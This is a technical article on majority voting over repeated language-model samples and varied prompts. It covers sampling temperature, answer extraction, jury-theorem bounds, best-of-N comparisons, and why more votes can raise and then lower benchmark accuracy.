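# Voting over repeated samples and varied prompts to improve language-model answers: when the majority helps and when it fails

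## Sampling a language model, varying its prompt and counting votes

A large language model is a program that continues text, usually with some randomness, so asking it the same question twice can produce two different answers. Voting uses this variation. A user asks the model the same question many times and keeps the most common final answer. This requires no retraining, but generating ten answers takes roughly ten times as much computation as generating one.

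The best-known form of voting is self-consistency, which Wang, Wei and colleagues introduced in *Self-Consistency Improves Chain of Thought Reasoning in Language Models* (2022). It takes every vote from the same prompt. The method raised accuracy by up to 17.9 percentage points on one benchmark of school arithmetic. Other forms change the prompt between votes, for example by rewording the question. Both approaches can also make answers worse, because a model may give a particular wrong answer more often than the right one.

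### How a model chooses its words

Language models work in tokens, which are words, pieces of words or punctuation marks. From the text so far, the model computes a score for every token in a fixed vocabulary, often of tens or hundreds of thousands of entries. A function called softmax turns the scores z into probabilities p:

pᵢ = exp(zᵢ / T) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ / T)

The temperature, T, controls how random each choice is. In *The Token Not Taken*, Hydari and Iqbal (2026) work through a toy example of a customer-service assistant with four possible next tokens, which have scores of 2.5, 1.35, 1.0 and −1.0.

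| Next token | T = 0.5 | T = 1 | T = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| look up the order | 0.869 | 0.637 | 0.453 |
| escalate the case | 0.087 | 0.202 | 0.255 |
| ask for clarification | 0.043 | 0.142 | 0.214 |
| deny the request | 0.001 | 0.019 | 0.079 |

The software draws one token according to these probabilities, appends it to the text and repeats the process. A low temperature concentrates the draws on the most likely token, and a high one spreads them across more tokens. At a temperature of zero the formula would divide by zero, so most software instead takes the most likely token every time, which is called greedy decoding. Many systems also exclude unlikely tokens before drawing. Top-k sampling keeps the k most likely tokens, and top-p sampling keeps the smallest group whose probabilities add up to at least p.

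A sample is one complete answer drawn in this way. The model computes each token from the text before it, so an early difference affects everything after it. Small chances of drawing a less probable token also add up over a long answer. If the most probable token had a probability of 0.99 at each of 100 steps, a sample would match the whole greedy answer only about 37% of the time.

Temperature zero removes the random draw, but outputs can still vary. Computers round when they add decimal numbers, so the order of addition affects the last digits. When two tokens have almost equal scores, this rounding can change which one scores higher. *How Much Determinism Can Fine-Tuning Buy?* (2026) traces the effect to servers that process several users' requests together and choose the order of addition according to the size of the batch. *Understanding and Mitigating Numerical Sources of Nondeterminism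 in LLM Inference* (2025) found that greedy decoding gave different outputs across 12 combinations of processor type, processor count and batch size, and that 32-bit arithmetic almost eliminated the differences. Reruns at temperature zero are still a poor source of votes, because rounding only changes the choice between nearly tied tokens and leaves the model's other alternatives unexplored.

Users cannot always set the temperature. In its developer documentation, Anthropic tells users of its recent Claude models to leave out temperature, top-p and top-k. According to an error message quoted in *GPT-5 models*, a thread on OpenAI's developer forum, GPT-5 mini accepts only the default temperature of 1. Anyone voting with such a model must accept the provider's level of randomness or vary the prompt.

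### Chains of thought

Chain-of-thought prompting gets a model to write out intermediate steps before its answer. The prompt either contains a few worked examples or, as Xiao and Zhu (2026) describe in *Foundations of Large Language Models*, adds an instruction such as "Let's think step by step". Newer reasoning models write these steps without the instruction because their developers trained them with rewards for reaching correct answers. Hydari and Iqbal point out that this reasoning is still a sequence of tokens even when a provider hides it, and that sampling can produce different reasoning from one run to the next.

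An example from Wang and colleagues shows how a model's reasoning can vary on the same problem. Henry makes a 60-mile bike trip, stopping first after 20 miles and again 15 miles before the end, and the task is to find the distance between the stops. Under greedy decoding, Google's PaLM model subtracted 20 from 60 but did not subtract the last 15 miles, and answered 40. One sampled chain subtracted both distances and reached 25. Another placed the second stop at mile 45, subtracted 20 and also reached 25.

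The intuition behind the vote is that correct chains of reasoning should reach the same answer, though their steps may differ, while mistakes should lead to many different answers. Wang and colleagues proposed this as a hypothesis, and whether it holds depends on the question. If a model tended to forget the last 15 miles, most samples could agree on the wrong answer, 40.

### From text to a count

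Before counting votes, a program has to find the final answer in each sample. Wang and colleagues' prompts led the model to finish with "The answer is", and for arithmetic their program took the first number after that phrase. The choice of rule can greatly affect measured accuracy. Verma (2026), in *Inference for Reasoning Models*, generated one set of answers to 1,319 school arithmetic problems and scored the same text under three extraction rules. Taking the last number in each response gave an accuracy of 90.37%, and taking the number after a fixed marker gave 87.87%. A looser search for phrases such as "final answer" gave 54.59%, because it sometimes picked up intermediate arithmetic. A faulty rule can also change the winner of a vote. Because the program applies the same rule to every sample, it can repeat a mistake and count several votes for a wrong answer.

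Some samples contain no answer to extract. When Verma limited responses to 256 tokens, 59.2% of them reached the limit. A voting program needs a policy for samples without an answer, such as discarding them or drawing replacements.

The next step is normalisation, which puts equivalent answers into one form so that they count as votes for the same answer. The program has to handle commas, signs, units, percentages and fractions. Xiao and Zhu give three sample solutions to a coin-tossing problem. Two are correct and end in 3/8 and 0.375, while the third ends in 33.3%. Comparing the raw strings produces a three-way tie, but treating 3/8 and 0.375 as the same number gives the correct answer two votes out of three.

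With N samples and extracted answers a₁ to a_N, the voting rule is:

â = argmaxₐ Σᵢ 1(aᵢ = a)

The term 1(aᵢ = a) equals 1 when sample i gave the answer a, and 0 otherwise. The sum is therefore the number of votes for a, and the rule returns the answer with the largest sum. Suppose seven samples on Henry's trip give 25, 40, 25, 45, 40, 25 and 45. The answer 25 gets three votes, and 40 and 45 get two each, so the rule returns 25, which is correct. Three of seven votes is a plurality, meaning more votes than any other answer received, but a majority would take four. Most "majority voting" with language models is plurality voting.

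Such narrow wins are easily overturned. If the first sample read "25 miles" and the program failed to match it with "25", all three answers would have two votes. The self-consistency baseline that Chen, Aksitov and colleagues used in *Universal Self-Consistency for Large Language Model Generation* (2023) breaks ties by taking the earliest of the tied responses. Under that rule, the vote would return 40.

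The count disregards the reasoning and looks only at where it ended. In terms of probability, it estimates the model's answer distribution, that is, the probability of each final answer given a fixed prompt and settings:

P(a | x) = Σᵣ P(r, a | x)

Here x is the prompt including the question, and the sum runs over every chain of reasoning r that could lead to a. An answer reached by many moderately likely chains can thus outrank the answer reached by the single most likely chain. Wang and colleagues also tried weighting each vote by the model's probability for that sample, adjusted for length. PaLM scored 74.1% on school arithmetic with the weights and 74.4% with the plain count, so weighting did not help there.

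### Ways to vary the prompt

A prompt variant is one of several prompts that put the same question. For Henry's trip, the variants could include:

- a paraphrase, such as "How far apart were Henry's two stops?";
- other worked examples ahead of the question, or the same examples in another order;
- in a multiple-choice version, the same answer options in another order;
- a role, such as "You are a patient maths teacher";
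- a suggested method, such as marking the stops on a line or working back from the end of the trip;
- a request for equations or a short program in place of prose;
- a translation into another language;
- a learned prefix, which is a set of numbers found by training and placed ahead of the question in place of words.

These changes can affect the accuracy of each vote as well as how much the votes differ. Verma gave the model Qwen3-8B the same five examples in five different orders and tested it on 1,000 multiple-choice questions. Accuracy ranged from 35.8% to 69.8%. One model and five orders are too few to establish the typical effect, but they show that a seemingly harmless change can have a large one. In Wang and colleagues' tests of an older Google model, LaMDA, replacing the prose in the worked examples with equations cut greedy accuracy on school arithmetic from 17.1% to 5.0%. If a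 vote gives equal weight to a good prompt and a bad one, the bad prompt may lower accuracy more than the variety raises it.

Votes can differ because of the random draw of tokens, the prompt, or the model. Self-consistency keeps the prompt and model fixed and relies on the random draw. A vote over prompt variants can use greedy decoding, so that nearly all the difference comes from the prompt, and a vote over several models can use the same prompt for each. Xiao and Zhu note that users can combine these methods. That may help in practice, but an experimenter who changes the prompt and resamples at the same time cannot tell which of the two produced a gain.

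Xiao and Zhu treat the choice of prompt as one more source of uncertainty to average over. For a problem q:

P(a | q) = Σₓ P(a | x) P(x | q)

P(x | q) is the weight given to each prompt x that could express the problem, and most people weight their prompts equally. Resampling a single prompt estimates P(a | x) only for that wording. If the wording leads the model to a mistake, more samples will repeat the mistake, but other wordings may avoid it. If the model has learned something wrong, every wording may produce the same mistake, and only a different model or an outside check would help. Xiao and Zhu also expect stronger models to react less to small changes of wording, which would make varying the prompt less useful.

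### Answers that are hard to count

Voting suits questions with short answers that a program can compare, such as a number, a multiple-choice letter, or yes or no. Two good summaries of a report will almost never match word for word, so a plain count would give each one vote.

For computer code, a program can get around this by running every candidate on the same inputs, grouping the candidates that produce the same output, and returning one from the largest group. For other free text, Chen and colleagues proposed Universal Self-Consistency, which puts all the responses into one new prompt and asks a model to choose the most consistent one. A version of that prompt in *Scalable Best-of-N Selection for Large Language Models via Self-Certainty* (2025) contains the instruction "Select the most consistent response based on majority consensus."

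Chen and colleagues tested the method mostly with eight samples per question. On school arithmetic, where answers can be counted directly, the model's choice scored 90.2%, compared with 90.4% for counting. On database queries, it scored 45.5%, compared with 45.6% for grouping queries by their output and 42.4% for greedy decoding. On TruthfulQA, a set of open questions that invite common misconceptions, it raised the share of truthful answers from 62.1% to 67.7%, as judged by another language model. Accuracy on school arithmetic fell with 16 samples. Chen and colleagues suggest that the model had more trouble with the longer prompt and that models count imperfectly. Counting with a program is safer where possible.

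Oh and Lee (2025), in *Latent Self-Consistency for Reliable Majority-Set Selection in Short- and Long-Answer Reasoning*, also found that methods built for free text lose accuracy on short answers. Their alternative compares learned numerical summaries of the responses and picks the response closest in meaning to the rest. This adds at most 0.9% to the running time.

### Best-of-N and coverage

Best-of-N also draws N samples, but it returns the one that a verifier scores highest. A verifier is a program or model that judges whether an answer is correct. A good verifier can pick out a correct answer that appeared only once, which a vote would usually discard. Xiao and Zhu warn that a weak verifier can reward flawed reasoning.

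Coverage, or pass@k, is the share of questions on which at least one of k samples is correct. It measures what a perfect selector could achieve with those samples. The selection gap is coverage minus the accuracy of the answers returned. Moghe and Chin (2026), in *Cost-Effective Agent Harnesses for Abstract Reasoning and Generalization on ARC-AGI-1*, measured how much their system lost to imperfect selection on a set of visual puzzles. The system wrote candidate programs and ran them on each puzzle's solved examples. Choosing programs by the results achieved about 95% of what perfect selection would have, so further progress had to come from better candidates.

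Many questions have no solved examples and no reliable verifier, so the frequency of an answer may be the only evidence available. When is the most frequent answer more likely to be correct than a single sampled answer, and does varying the prompt add any benefit over resampling the same one?

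## Theory for one question: the vote converges on the model's most common answer

In 1785 the Marquis de Condorcet, a French mathematician, worked out how the size of a jury affects its chance of reaching the right verdict by majority vote. His jury theorem assumes a question with two possible answers and voters who decide independently, each with the same probability p of being right.

### Two possible answers

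With an odd number of votes n, the majority is right whenever at least (n + 1)/2 of the votes are right. The chance of that is:

P(n) = Σₖ C(n, k) pᵏ (1 − p)ⁿ⁻ᵏ, for k from (n + 1)/2 to n

C(n, k) is the number of ways exactly k of the n votes can be right. With p = 0.6 and three votes, the probability of exactly two right votes is 3 × 0.6² × 0.4 = 0.432 and the probability of three is 0.6³ = 0.216, so the majority is right with probability 0.648.

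| Accuracy of one vote | 3 votes | 5 votes | 21 votes | 101 votes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 0.648 | 0.683 | 0.826 | 0.979 |
| 0.4 | 0.352 | 0.317 | 0.174 | 0.021 |

The rows mirror each other because a voter who is right 40% of the time is wrong 60% of the time, and majority voting makes the more common outcome even more likely. Two extra votes change the result only if one side led by a single vote and both new votes go to the other side. At p = 0.6, going from three votes to five turns a wrong result right with probability 0.104 and a right result wrong with probability 0.069, a net gain of 0.035. At p = 0.4 these two probabilities swap. At p = 0.5 they are equal, so extra votes don't change the majority's accuracy.

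Samples from a language model fit the assumption of independence better than jurors do. Jurors hear the same speeches and talk to each other, whereas a model starts each sample from the prompt with new random draws. In *When More Sampling Hurts*, Bay and Yearick (2026) compared five separate runs of a small model on the same mathematics problems. After adjusting for the difficulty of each problem, they found a correlation of about 0.0007 between attempts. Independent samples can still share a mistake. If a model gives a particular wrong answer 60% of the time, a larger vote will return that answer more reliably.

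### More than two answers

Most questions put to language models have more than two possible answers. Let p(a) be the probability that the model gives answer a. As votes accumulate, the share for each answer approaches p(a) by the law of large numbers, so the plurality vote converges on the model's most common answer. The accuracy of the vote therefore tends to 1 if that answer is right and to 0 if it is wrong. Condorcet's theorem is the special case with two answers, where the right answer is the most common one exactly when its probability is above 0.5.

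When a question has more than two possible answers, the right one can win with much less than half the votes. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) gives the example of a model that is right only 30% of the time. If seven wrong answers share the other 70% equally, each has a probability of 0.10, and the vote converges on the right answer. If instead one wrong answer has a probability of 0.45 and the remaining 0.25 is spread among others, the vote converges on that wrong answer, even though a single sample is still right 30% of the time. Single-sample accuracy alone determines the result only at the extremes. Above 50%, the right answer must be the most common. On a question with four options, a right answer with a probability below 25% cannot be the most common, because at least one option has a probability of 25% or more.

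Scattered errors occur in practice. Bay and Yearick found that, across 500 mathematics problems, the right answer was the most common one on 45% but had more than half the votes on only 20%.

*Increasing LLM response trustworthiness using voting ensembles* (2025) proves a theorem about votes between two answers, one right and one wrong. Each response gives the right answer with probability (1 − η)(1 − δ), the wrong answer with probability (1 − η)δ, and neither with probability η. As the number of votes grows, the vote's accuracy approaches a limit that depends only on δ, the question's "deceptiveness". Responses that give neither answer don't change this limit, but they increase the number of samples needed to approach it. If they make up half of all responses, the vote needs about twice as many samples.

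Accuracy can rise with more samples at first even when the vote eventually converges on a wrong answer. Suppose the right answer has a probability of 0.40, one wrong answer has 0.41, and the remaining 0.19 is scattered over answers that hardly ever repeat. A single sample is right 40% of the time, a vote over three samples about 43%, and a vote over 100 about 46%, because voting eliminates the scattered errors first. Only a very large vote can separate the two leading answers. With 10,000 samples, the vote is right about 13% of the time, and its accuracy keeps falling towards zero as more are added. *The Hitchhiker's Guide* lists steady improvement with more samples as a property of self-consistency, but this cannot hold for a question whose most common answer is wrong.

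### How many votes the gap requires

The number of votes needed to find the most common answer depends mainly on how much more probable it is than the runner-up. Let their probabilities be p₁ and p₂, and let Δ = p₁ − p₂. Each sample adds 1 to the most common answer's vote margin over the runner-up with probability p₁, subtracts 1 with probability p₂, and otherwise leaves it unchanged. The change has mean Δ and variance p₁ + p₂ − Δ².

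After N samples the expected margin is NΔ, while its standard deviation is √(N(p₁ + p₂ − Δ²)). The margin grows in proportion to N and the noise only in proportion to √N, so the leader eventually pulls clear. Under a normal approximation, the leader is ahead with 95% probability when the expected margin is 1.645 standard deviations above zero. Solving for N gives:

N ≈ 1.645² × (p₁ + p₂ − Δ²) / Δ²

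In the following examples the top two answers always share 70% of the probability.

| Most common answer | Runner-up | Gap | Votes for 95% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.60 | 0.10 | 0.50 | about 5 |
| 0.50 | 0.20 | 0.30 | about 18 |
| 0.40 | 0.30 | 0.10 | about 190 |
| 0.375 | 0.325 | 0.05 | about 750 |
| 0.36 | 0.34 | 0.02 | about 4,700 |

Halving a small gap roughly quadruples the number of votes needed. The approximation is less accurate when N is small. For answer probabilities of 0.60 and 0.10, an exact calculation gives the leader a 90% chance of being strictly ahead after five votes and a 96% chance after eight. The formula also covers only one rival, and several close rivals would require more votes.

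Dufour, Gardès and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Neural Thickets Without Weight Perturbations*, prove a bound that covers all competing answers at once. If the model can give m different answers, a vote over K independent responses returns the most common one with probability at least 1 − (m − 1) exp(−KΔ²/2). For four answers and a gap Δ of 0.10, the bound guarantees a 95% probability after about 820 votes. That is well above 190 because the bound has to hold for every distribution with that gap.

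A user who does not know the gap must decide when to stop from the votes themselves, which is harder. *Adaptive Self-Consistency* (Huang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) gives the lowest expected number of samples such a procedure can achieve. For a small gap, it is about 4p̄/Δ² × ln(1/δ), where p̄ is the average of p₁ and p₂ and δ is the permitted chance of returning the wrong leader. For answers with probabilities of 0.40, 0.30, 0.20 and 0.10, the exact multiplier of ln(1/δ) is 139.5, which gives about 420 samples at δ = 0.05. This figure is approximate because the formula becomes exact only as δ approaches zero. In all three calculations, the number of samples needed grows as 1/Δ².

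### The comparison with best-of-N

Best-of-N with a perfect verifier needs the right answer to appear only once, while a vote needs it to appear more often than every other answer. *Sample Complexity and Representation Ability of Test-time Scaling Paradigms* (Huang, Li and colleagues, 2025) compares the two on questions whose most common answer is right. It proves that the chance of success is at least 1 − δ once N reaches 2 ln(1/δ)/Δ² for voting and 2 ln(1/δ)/Δ for best-of-N. With a gap of Δ = 0.10 and δ = 0.05, voting needs about 600 samples and best-of-N about 60. The paper also proves that some distributions require numbers of this order. With 1/Δ² samples or fewer for voting, or 1/Δ or fewer for best-of-N, there is a distribution on which the method has a fixed chance of failure.

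These are worst cases, and they arise on different kinds of question. The proof for best-of-N uses the gap only as a lower limit on the probability of the right answer. When the right answer has probability 0.40 and its rival 0.30, six samples contain a right answer with probability 1 − 0.6⁶, or 95%, while a vote needs about 190 samples to reach the same chance of success. Best-of-N comes close to its worst case when the right answer is rare. If the right answer has probability 0.10 and the wrong answers are so scattered that none ever repeats, the gap is still about 0.10. Best-of-N then needs 29 samples for a 95% chance of success, and a vote needs 46, because it succeeds as soon as the right answer appears twice. Voting therefore needs far more samples than best-of-N when two common answers are almost equally likely, but a small gap alone does not have this effect.

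When the most common answer is wrong, drawing more samples makes voting less accurate but can make best-of-N more accurate. Wang, Chen and colleagues (2025) show in *On the Effect of Sampling Diversity in Scaling LLM Inference* that, with a perfect verifier, the accuracy of best-of-N approaches 1 as samples are added, provided the right answer has a nonzero probability. For example, if the right answer has probability 0.30 and a wrong one 0.45, ten samples contain a right answer 97% of the time, but the vote becomes steadily more likely to return the wrong one as the number of samples grows.

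These results assume a verifier that always recognises a right answer. *Sample More, Reflect Less* (2026) tested models of 1.5 to 7 billion parameters as judges of their own work. It compared letting the model choose the best of eight samples with having a program take the most common answer among the same eight. The most common answer did better in every setting, by 1.3 to 17.3 percentage points. A poor judge can therefore more than cancel the theoretical advantage of best-of-N.

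Without a verifier, a user can sometimes reduce the number of samples by extracting more information from each one. At the end of a chain of reasoning on a multiple-choice question, the model computes a probability for every option before the software draws one. Huang, Zhang and colleagues analysed votes that add up these probabilities instead of counting the drawn letters. If each chain puts all its probability on one option, the result is the same as an ordinary vote, and the number of samples needed still grows as 1/Δ². If every chain gives the same probabilities, the number grows only as 1/Δ, as it does for best-of-N in its worst case. The method requires access to the probabilities and a fixed list of answers, and it still converges on the model's most common answer, whether or not that answer is right.

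### Several prompts as one averaged distribution

When votes come from several prompts, the same law applies to the average over prompts that Xiao and Zhu describe. This average weights each prompt's answer probabilities, p(a | x), by wₓ, the prompt's share of the votes. As votes accumulate, each answer's share approaches its average probability, so the pooled vote converges on the answer with the highest average probability. *Best-of-∞* (Komiyama, Oba and Oyamada, 2025) derives this result for weighted votes over different models, and the algebra is the same for prompts. The winning answer may not be the most common one under any single prompt.

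The table gives three invented examples, each with three prompts that contribute equally to the vote. A is the right answer, and any remaining probability is spread over answers not shown.

| Answers under each prompt | Average | Limit with one prompt | Limit with all three |
|---|---|---|---|
| A 0.40 under every prompt; a different wrong answer (B, C or D) 0.45 under each | A 0.40; B, C and D 0.15 each | wrong | right |
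| A 0.40 and B 0.45 under every prompt | A 0.40; B 0.45 | wrong | wrong |
| A 0.50 and B 0.40 under one prompt; A 0.30 and B 0.50 under the other two | A 0.37; B 0.47 | right with the good prompt | wrong |

When each prompt has a different most common wrong answer, pooling their votes can make the right answer, A, the most common overall. A single sample is still right only 40% of the time, but the wrong votes are now divided among B, C and D, so A's expected share is 0.25 above each of theirs. With about 21 votes, A has a 95% chance of beating any given one of them, and with about 35 it has the same chance of beating all three. A stays ahead even if the prompts supply unequal shares of the votes, as long as no prompt supplies more than eight-ninths.

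When all three prompts favour the same mistake, their average answer distribution is identical to each prompt's own, so more votes only make B more certain to win. After 100 votes, the winning answer is right about 29% of the time, compared with 40% for a single sample.

Different models can also make the same mistakes. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), models that got a multiple-choice question wrong picked the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. Some of this agreement would arise by chance, since a multiple-choice question offers few wrong options. A vote of 15 models scored 84.3%, less than the best single model's 90.5%, although at least one model was right on 98.4% of the questions. Answers from one model under several prompts have even more in common than answers from several models, because the same training produced them all.

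In the example with one good prompt, the pooled vote converges on B because the two weak prompts outvote the good one. Votes from the good prompt alone would converge on A, though with a gap of 0.10 this would take about 240 votes. For A to win the pooled vote, more than two-thirds of the votes would have to come from the good prompt.

*Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (2026) reports a comparable loss for groups of five models. Their plurality vote answered 78.1% of questions correctly, compared with 65.5% for the average member and 84.7% for the best. Voting over a mixture of prompts can therefore help someone who cannot tell which prompt is best, provided the vote beats the average prompt, but it may lower accuracy for someone who already knows the best one.

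### When variety in the prompts helps

The three examples follow from one condition. The pooled vote converges on the right answer A if, for every wrong answer b:

Σₓ wₓ [p(A | x) − p(b | x)] > 0

In words, A must beat each wrong answer on average over the prompts. Varying the prompts corrects the result when this condition holds for the mixture but fails for the single prompt that the user would otherwise have repeated. If it holds for both, variety can still reduce the number of votes needed by widening A's lead, or increase it by narrowing that lead. If one wrong answer beats A under every prompt, no division of the votes among the prompts can help, because A's margin over that answer is negative for every prompt and therefore negative on average. Variety can therefore correct the result only if some prompt already favours A or different prompts favour different wrong answers.

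The pooled vote can converge on a wrong answer even when most prompts favor the correct one. Suppose two prompts give the correct answer, A, a probability of 0.45 and a wrong answer, B, 0.40, while a third gives A 0.10 and B 0.80. The averages are 0.33 for A and 0.53 for B, so the pooled vote converges on B. Finding each prompt's winner first and then voting among the winners would return A by two to one. The same two-stage vote would fail in the example with three different mistakes, where the winners are B, C and D and A gets no votes. For the same reason, one greedy answer per prompt may not be enough to recover the correct answer, because an answer that comes second under every prompt appears only through repeated sampling from each.

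*Paraphrase Consensus Is Not Self-Consistency* (2026) makes a related distinction for programs that control robots, where each response is a set of movements rather than a choice from a list. It treats a response as the correct movement plus a bias from the wording and a random error. Repeating one instruction reduces the random error but not the bias. Paraphrasing the instruction replaces the bias of one wording with the average bias of several, which may be smaller or larger. The analogy with voting is imperfect because opposite errors in a movement can cancel, while wrong answers can only split the vote. Reducing randomness also always brings an average of movements closer to its target, but it makes a vote worse when the most common answer is wrong.

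Wang, Chen and colleagues argue that varied prompts tend to spread probability over more answers. This usually helps best-of-N, where any chance of a right answer counts. It helps a vote only if the leading wrong answer loses more probability than the right one, and they see no general reason to expect that. When they tested varied prompts with a vote on mathematics problems, they found no consistent gain.

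One advantage of prompts over random draws is that a user can test them in advance. Dufour and colleagues prove that selection on practice questions cannot improve a vote if the source of variation starts afresh on every question, as in ordinary sampling, because a draw's success on one question doesn't predict success on the next. Selection can help when the variation stays fixed across questions. Their experiments varied the model by adding a fixed set of random numbers to its token scores, not by changing the prompt. They kept the 50 versions that did best on 200 practice examples and had them vote. This scored 81.3% on a set of competition mathematics problems, compared with 77.7% for ordinary voting over 50 samples.

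The proof also applies to a fixed prompt. In the example with one good prompt and two weak ones, testing the prompts on practice questions could identify the weak ones, and dropping them would restore the right answer. But selecting prompts this way favours those that do well on average, so on a particular question it can turn a right plurality into a wrong one. A prompt may also have done well on the practice questions by luck.

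The theory cannot show which of these situations a real model is in, because it takes the probabilities as given, and votes can estimate those probabilities but cannot reveal which answer is right. Suppose three prompts each give A about 40 times in 100 and B about 45 times. These counts could mean that B is right and the vote is working as intended, or that A is right and all three prompts lead the model to the same mistake. An answer that comes second under every prompt could be right, with a different wrong answer first each time. It could also be a misconception that every prompt elicits, while the right answer comes first under only one. Distinguishing these cases requires questions with known answers, and a model's situation may differ from one question to the next.

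## Theory for a whole set of questions: why more votes can raise accuracy and then lower it

A benchmark score is an average over many questions. Most benchmarks contain some questions that the model usually gets right and others that it usually gets wrong. Because a vote converges on the model's most common answer, extra votes raise accuracy on the first kind and lower it on the second. The average can therefore rise at first and fall later, even if accuracy on each question only rises or only falls.

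A model's success rate on a question, q, is the probability that one sample is right. Suppose a test set of yes-or-no questions has q = 0.8 on half the questions and q = 0.45 on the other half.

| Votes | Accuracy where q = 0.8 | Accuracy where q = 0.45 | Whole set |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.800 | 0.450 | 0.6250 |
| 3 | 0.896 | 0.425 | 0.6606 |
| 5 | 0.942 | 0.407 | 0.6745 |
| 7 | 0.967 | 0.392 | 0.6792 |
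| 9 | 0.980 | 0.379 | 0.6795 |
| 11 | 0.988 | 0.367 | 0.6776 |
| 21 | 0.999 | 0.321 | 0.6600 |
| 101 | 1.000 | 0.156 | 0.5781 |

Accuracy peaks at nine votes. With 21 votes it falls back to roughly the three-vote level, and from 45 votes on it is lower than with a single sample. As the number of votes grows, accuracy approaches 0.50, because the majority ends up right on every question in the first half and wrong on every question in the second.

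### How two more votes change accuracy

Liu (2026), in *When Can Voting Help, Hurt, or Change Course?*, builds a full theory of these curves on one identity. On a binary question with success rate q, going from 2n + 1 votes to 2n + 3 changes the accuracy of the vote by:

C(2n + 1, n + 1) × [q(1 − q)]ⁿ⁺¹ × (2q − 1)

Two extra votes change the result only when they overturn a one-vote lead. They turn a wrong result right with probability C(2n + 1, n) qⁿ(1 − q)ⁿ⁺¹ × q². They turn a right result wrong with probability C(2n + 1, n + 1) qⁿ⁺¹(1 − q)ⁿ × (1 − q)². The two binomial coefficients are equal, so subtracting the second probability from the first gives the identity.

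The factor 2q − 1 makes the change positive when q is above one half and negative when it is below. The factor q(1 − q) determines how slowly the changes shrink as n grows. It is largest at q = 0.5, where it equals 0.25, and falls towards zero as q approaches 0 or 1. As n grows, the ratio of each change to the one before it approaches 4q(1 − q), which is 0.64 for the questions at 0.8 and 0.99 for those at 0.45.

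In the example, the first two extra votes raise accuracy on the easier questions by 0.096 and lower it on the harder ones by 0.025. Going from seven votes to nine adds 0.0138 on the easier questions and loses 0.0131 on the harder ones. From nine to eleven, the gain is only 0.0079 and the loss is 0.0117, so average accuracy starts to fall. Accuracy changes early on questions whose q is far from one half, so later changes in the average come mostly from questions whose q is close to one half. If the harder questions had q = 0.1 and the easier ones q = 0.55, the losses would come first and the gains would last longer.

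### The first observations, on GPT-3.5

Chen, Davis and colleagues (2024), in *Are More LM Calls All You Need?*, gave the first account of this rise and fall. They tested GPT-3.5 on multiple-choice questions from four benchmarks and averaged the results of voting over 1,000 runs. On high-school physics questions, accuracy first rose and then fell as they added votes. It rose on the easy questions and fell on the hard ones. When they had the model filter out answers it judged wrong before the vote, accuracy on the physics questions first fell and then rose. GPT-3.5 is old, so these curves are a poor guide to where a current model's accuracy would peak, but the mechanism does not depend on the model.

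The paper also analyses test sets with two kinds of question, like the one above. Let a share α of the questions have success rate p₁, above one half, and let the rest have p₂, below it. By the identity, the curve rises at first if α p₁(1 − p₁)(2p₁ − 1) is greater than (1 − α) p₂(1 − p₂)(1 − 2p₂). It later falls if p₂ is closer to one half than p₁ is. (The theorem as printed has the first inequality reversed, and would give a steady rise for the test set in the table.) When both conditions hold, the best number of votes, up to rounding, is:

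K* = 2 ln[α(2p₁ − 1) / ((1 − α)(1 − 2p₂))] / ln[p₂(1 − p₂) / (p₁(1 − p₁))]

For the example, this gives 8.2, and the best odd number is nine. Success rates vary across the questions in real benchmarks, so Chen, Davis and colleagues fitted a separate curve to each question and averaged the curves to predict the best number of votes.

### One starting accuracy, many curves

Single-sample accuracy says little about what voting will do. Liu constructed five test sets of binary questions, all with a single-sample accuracy of 0.75. Their accuracies at five votes and in the limit are:

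| Composition of the test set | 5 votes | Limit |
|---|---|---|
| 75% always right, 25% always wrong | 0.750 | 0.750 |
| 67% always right, 33% with q = 0.25 | 0.701 | 0.667 |
| 58% always right, 21% with q = 0.6, 21% with q = 0.2 | 0.738 | 0.792 |
| 70% with q = 0.9, 30% with q = 0.4 | 0.789 | 0.700 |
| 49% always right, 51% with q = 0.51 | 0.754 | 1.000 |

The third set loses accuracy up to five votes and then gains, while the fourth does the reverse. The fifth eventually reaches perfect accuracy, but so slowly that its accuracy is still only about 0.87 with 1,001 votes. An experiment that stopped at five or ten votes would rank these sets in the wrong order for large numbers of votes.

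To classify all possible curves, Liu pairs each success rate q with its mirror image, 1 − q, which has the same value of q(1 − q). Voting raises one by as much as it lowers the other, so equal numbers of questions with success rates of 0.8 and 0.2 average exactly 0.5 accuracy at every number of votes. Only the surplus on one side affects the curve. Liu's "signed voting signature" records this surplus, weighted by 2q − 1, for each value of q(1 − q). The signature and the complete curve determine each other.

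It follows that voting never lowers average accuracy if, at every distance from one half, at least as many questions lie above one half as below it. A test set can meet this condition even if it contains many systematic errors.

On questions with more than two options, the curve also depends on how widely the wrong answers are scattered, even with few votes. For example, if q is 0.4 and there are three options, a three-vote plurality is right with probability 0.352 when all the wrong samples agree, and 0.424 when each wrong sample is equally likely to pick either of the other two options and ties are broken at random.

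### How much a vote can lose

Voting can lower accuracy only so far, whatever the mix of questions. On binary questions with independent samples and an odd number of votes, the accuracy of the vote is at least 2μ − 1, where μ is the mean single-sample accuracy over the test set.

If q is at least one half, the vote is right with probability at least q, which is at least 2q − 1 because q cannot exceed 1. If q is below one half, 2q − 1 is negative, and probabilities cannot be negative. The vote's accuracy is therefore at least 2q − 1 on every question, so its average accuracy over the questions is at least 2μ − 1.

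Voting over any odd number of samples can at most double the error rate, so a model that is right 90% of the time on single samples will be right at least 80% of the time after voting. This bound can't be improved if it must hold for every number of votes. For example, if a model is always right on 80% of the questions and has a success rate just below one half on the other 20%, its single-sample accuracy is just under 90%, and its voting accuracy falls toward 80% as votes are added. The bound also holds for plurality votes on questions with more than two options and one right answer, because an answer with more than half the votes always wins.

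The possible loss in accuracy is much smaller when there are few votes. *Two Calls, Two Moments, and the Vote-Accuracy Curve of Repeated LLM Inference* (Liu, 2026) shows that three-vote accuracy is at least (9μ − 1)/8 when μ is 0.25 or more. At μ = 0.9 this bound is 88.75%, so three votes can lower accuracy by at most 1.25 percentage points.

### What two labelled samples per question reveal

*Two Calls* also shows how much a developer can learn by sampling each question in a validation set twice and marking both answers. Let ν be the share of questions on which both samples are right. With enough questions, μ gives the average of q and ν gives the average of q². Three-vote accuracy on a question is 3q² − 2q³, so only the average of q³ is missing. Because q lies between 0 and 1, the two known averages limit the third, and this gives:

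ν + 2(μ − ν)²/(1 − μ) ≤ three-vote accuracy ≤ 3ν − 2ν²/μ

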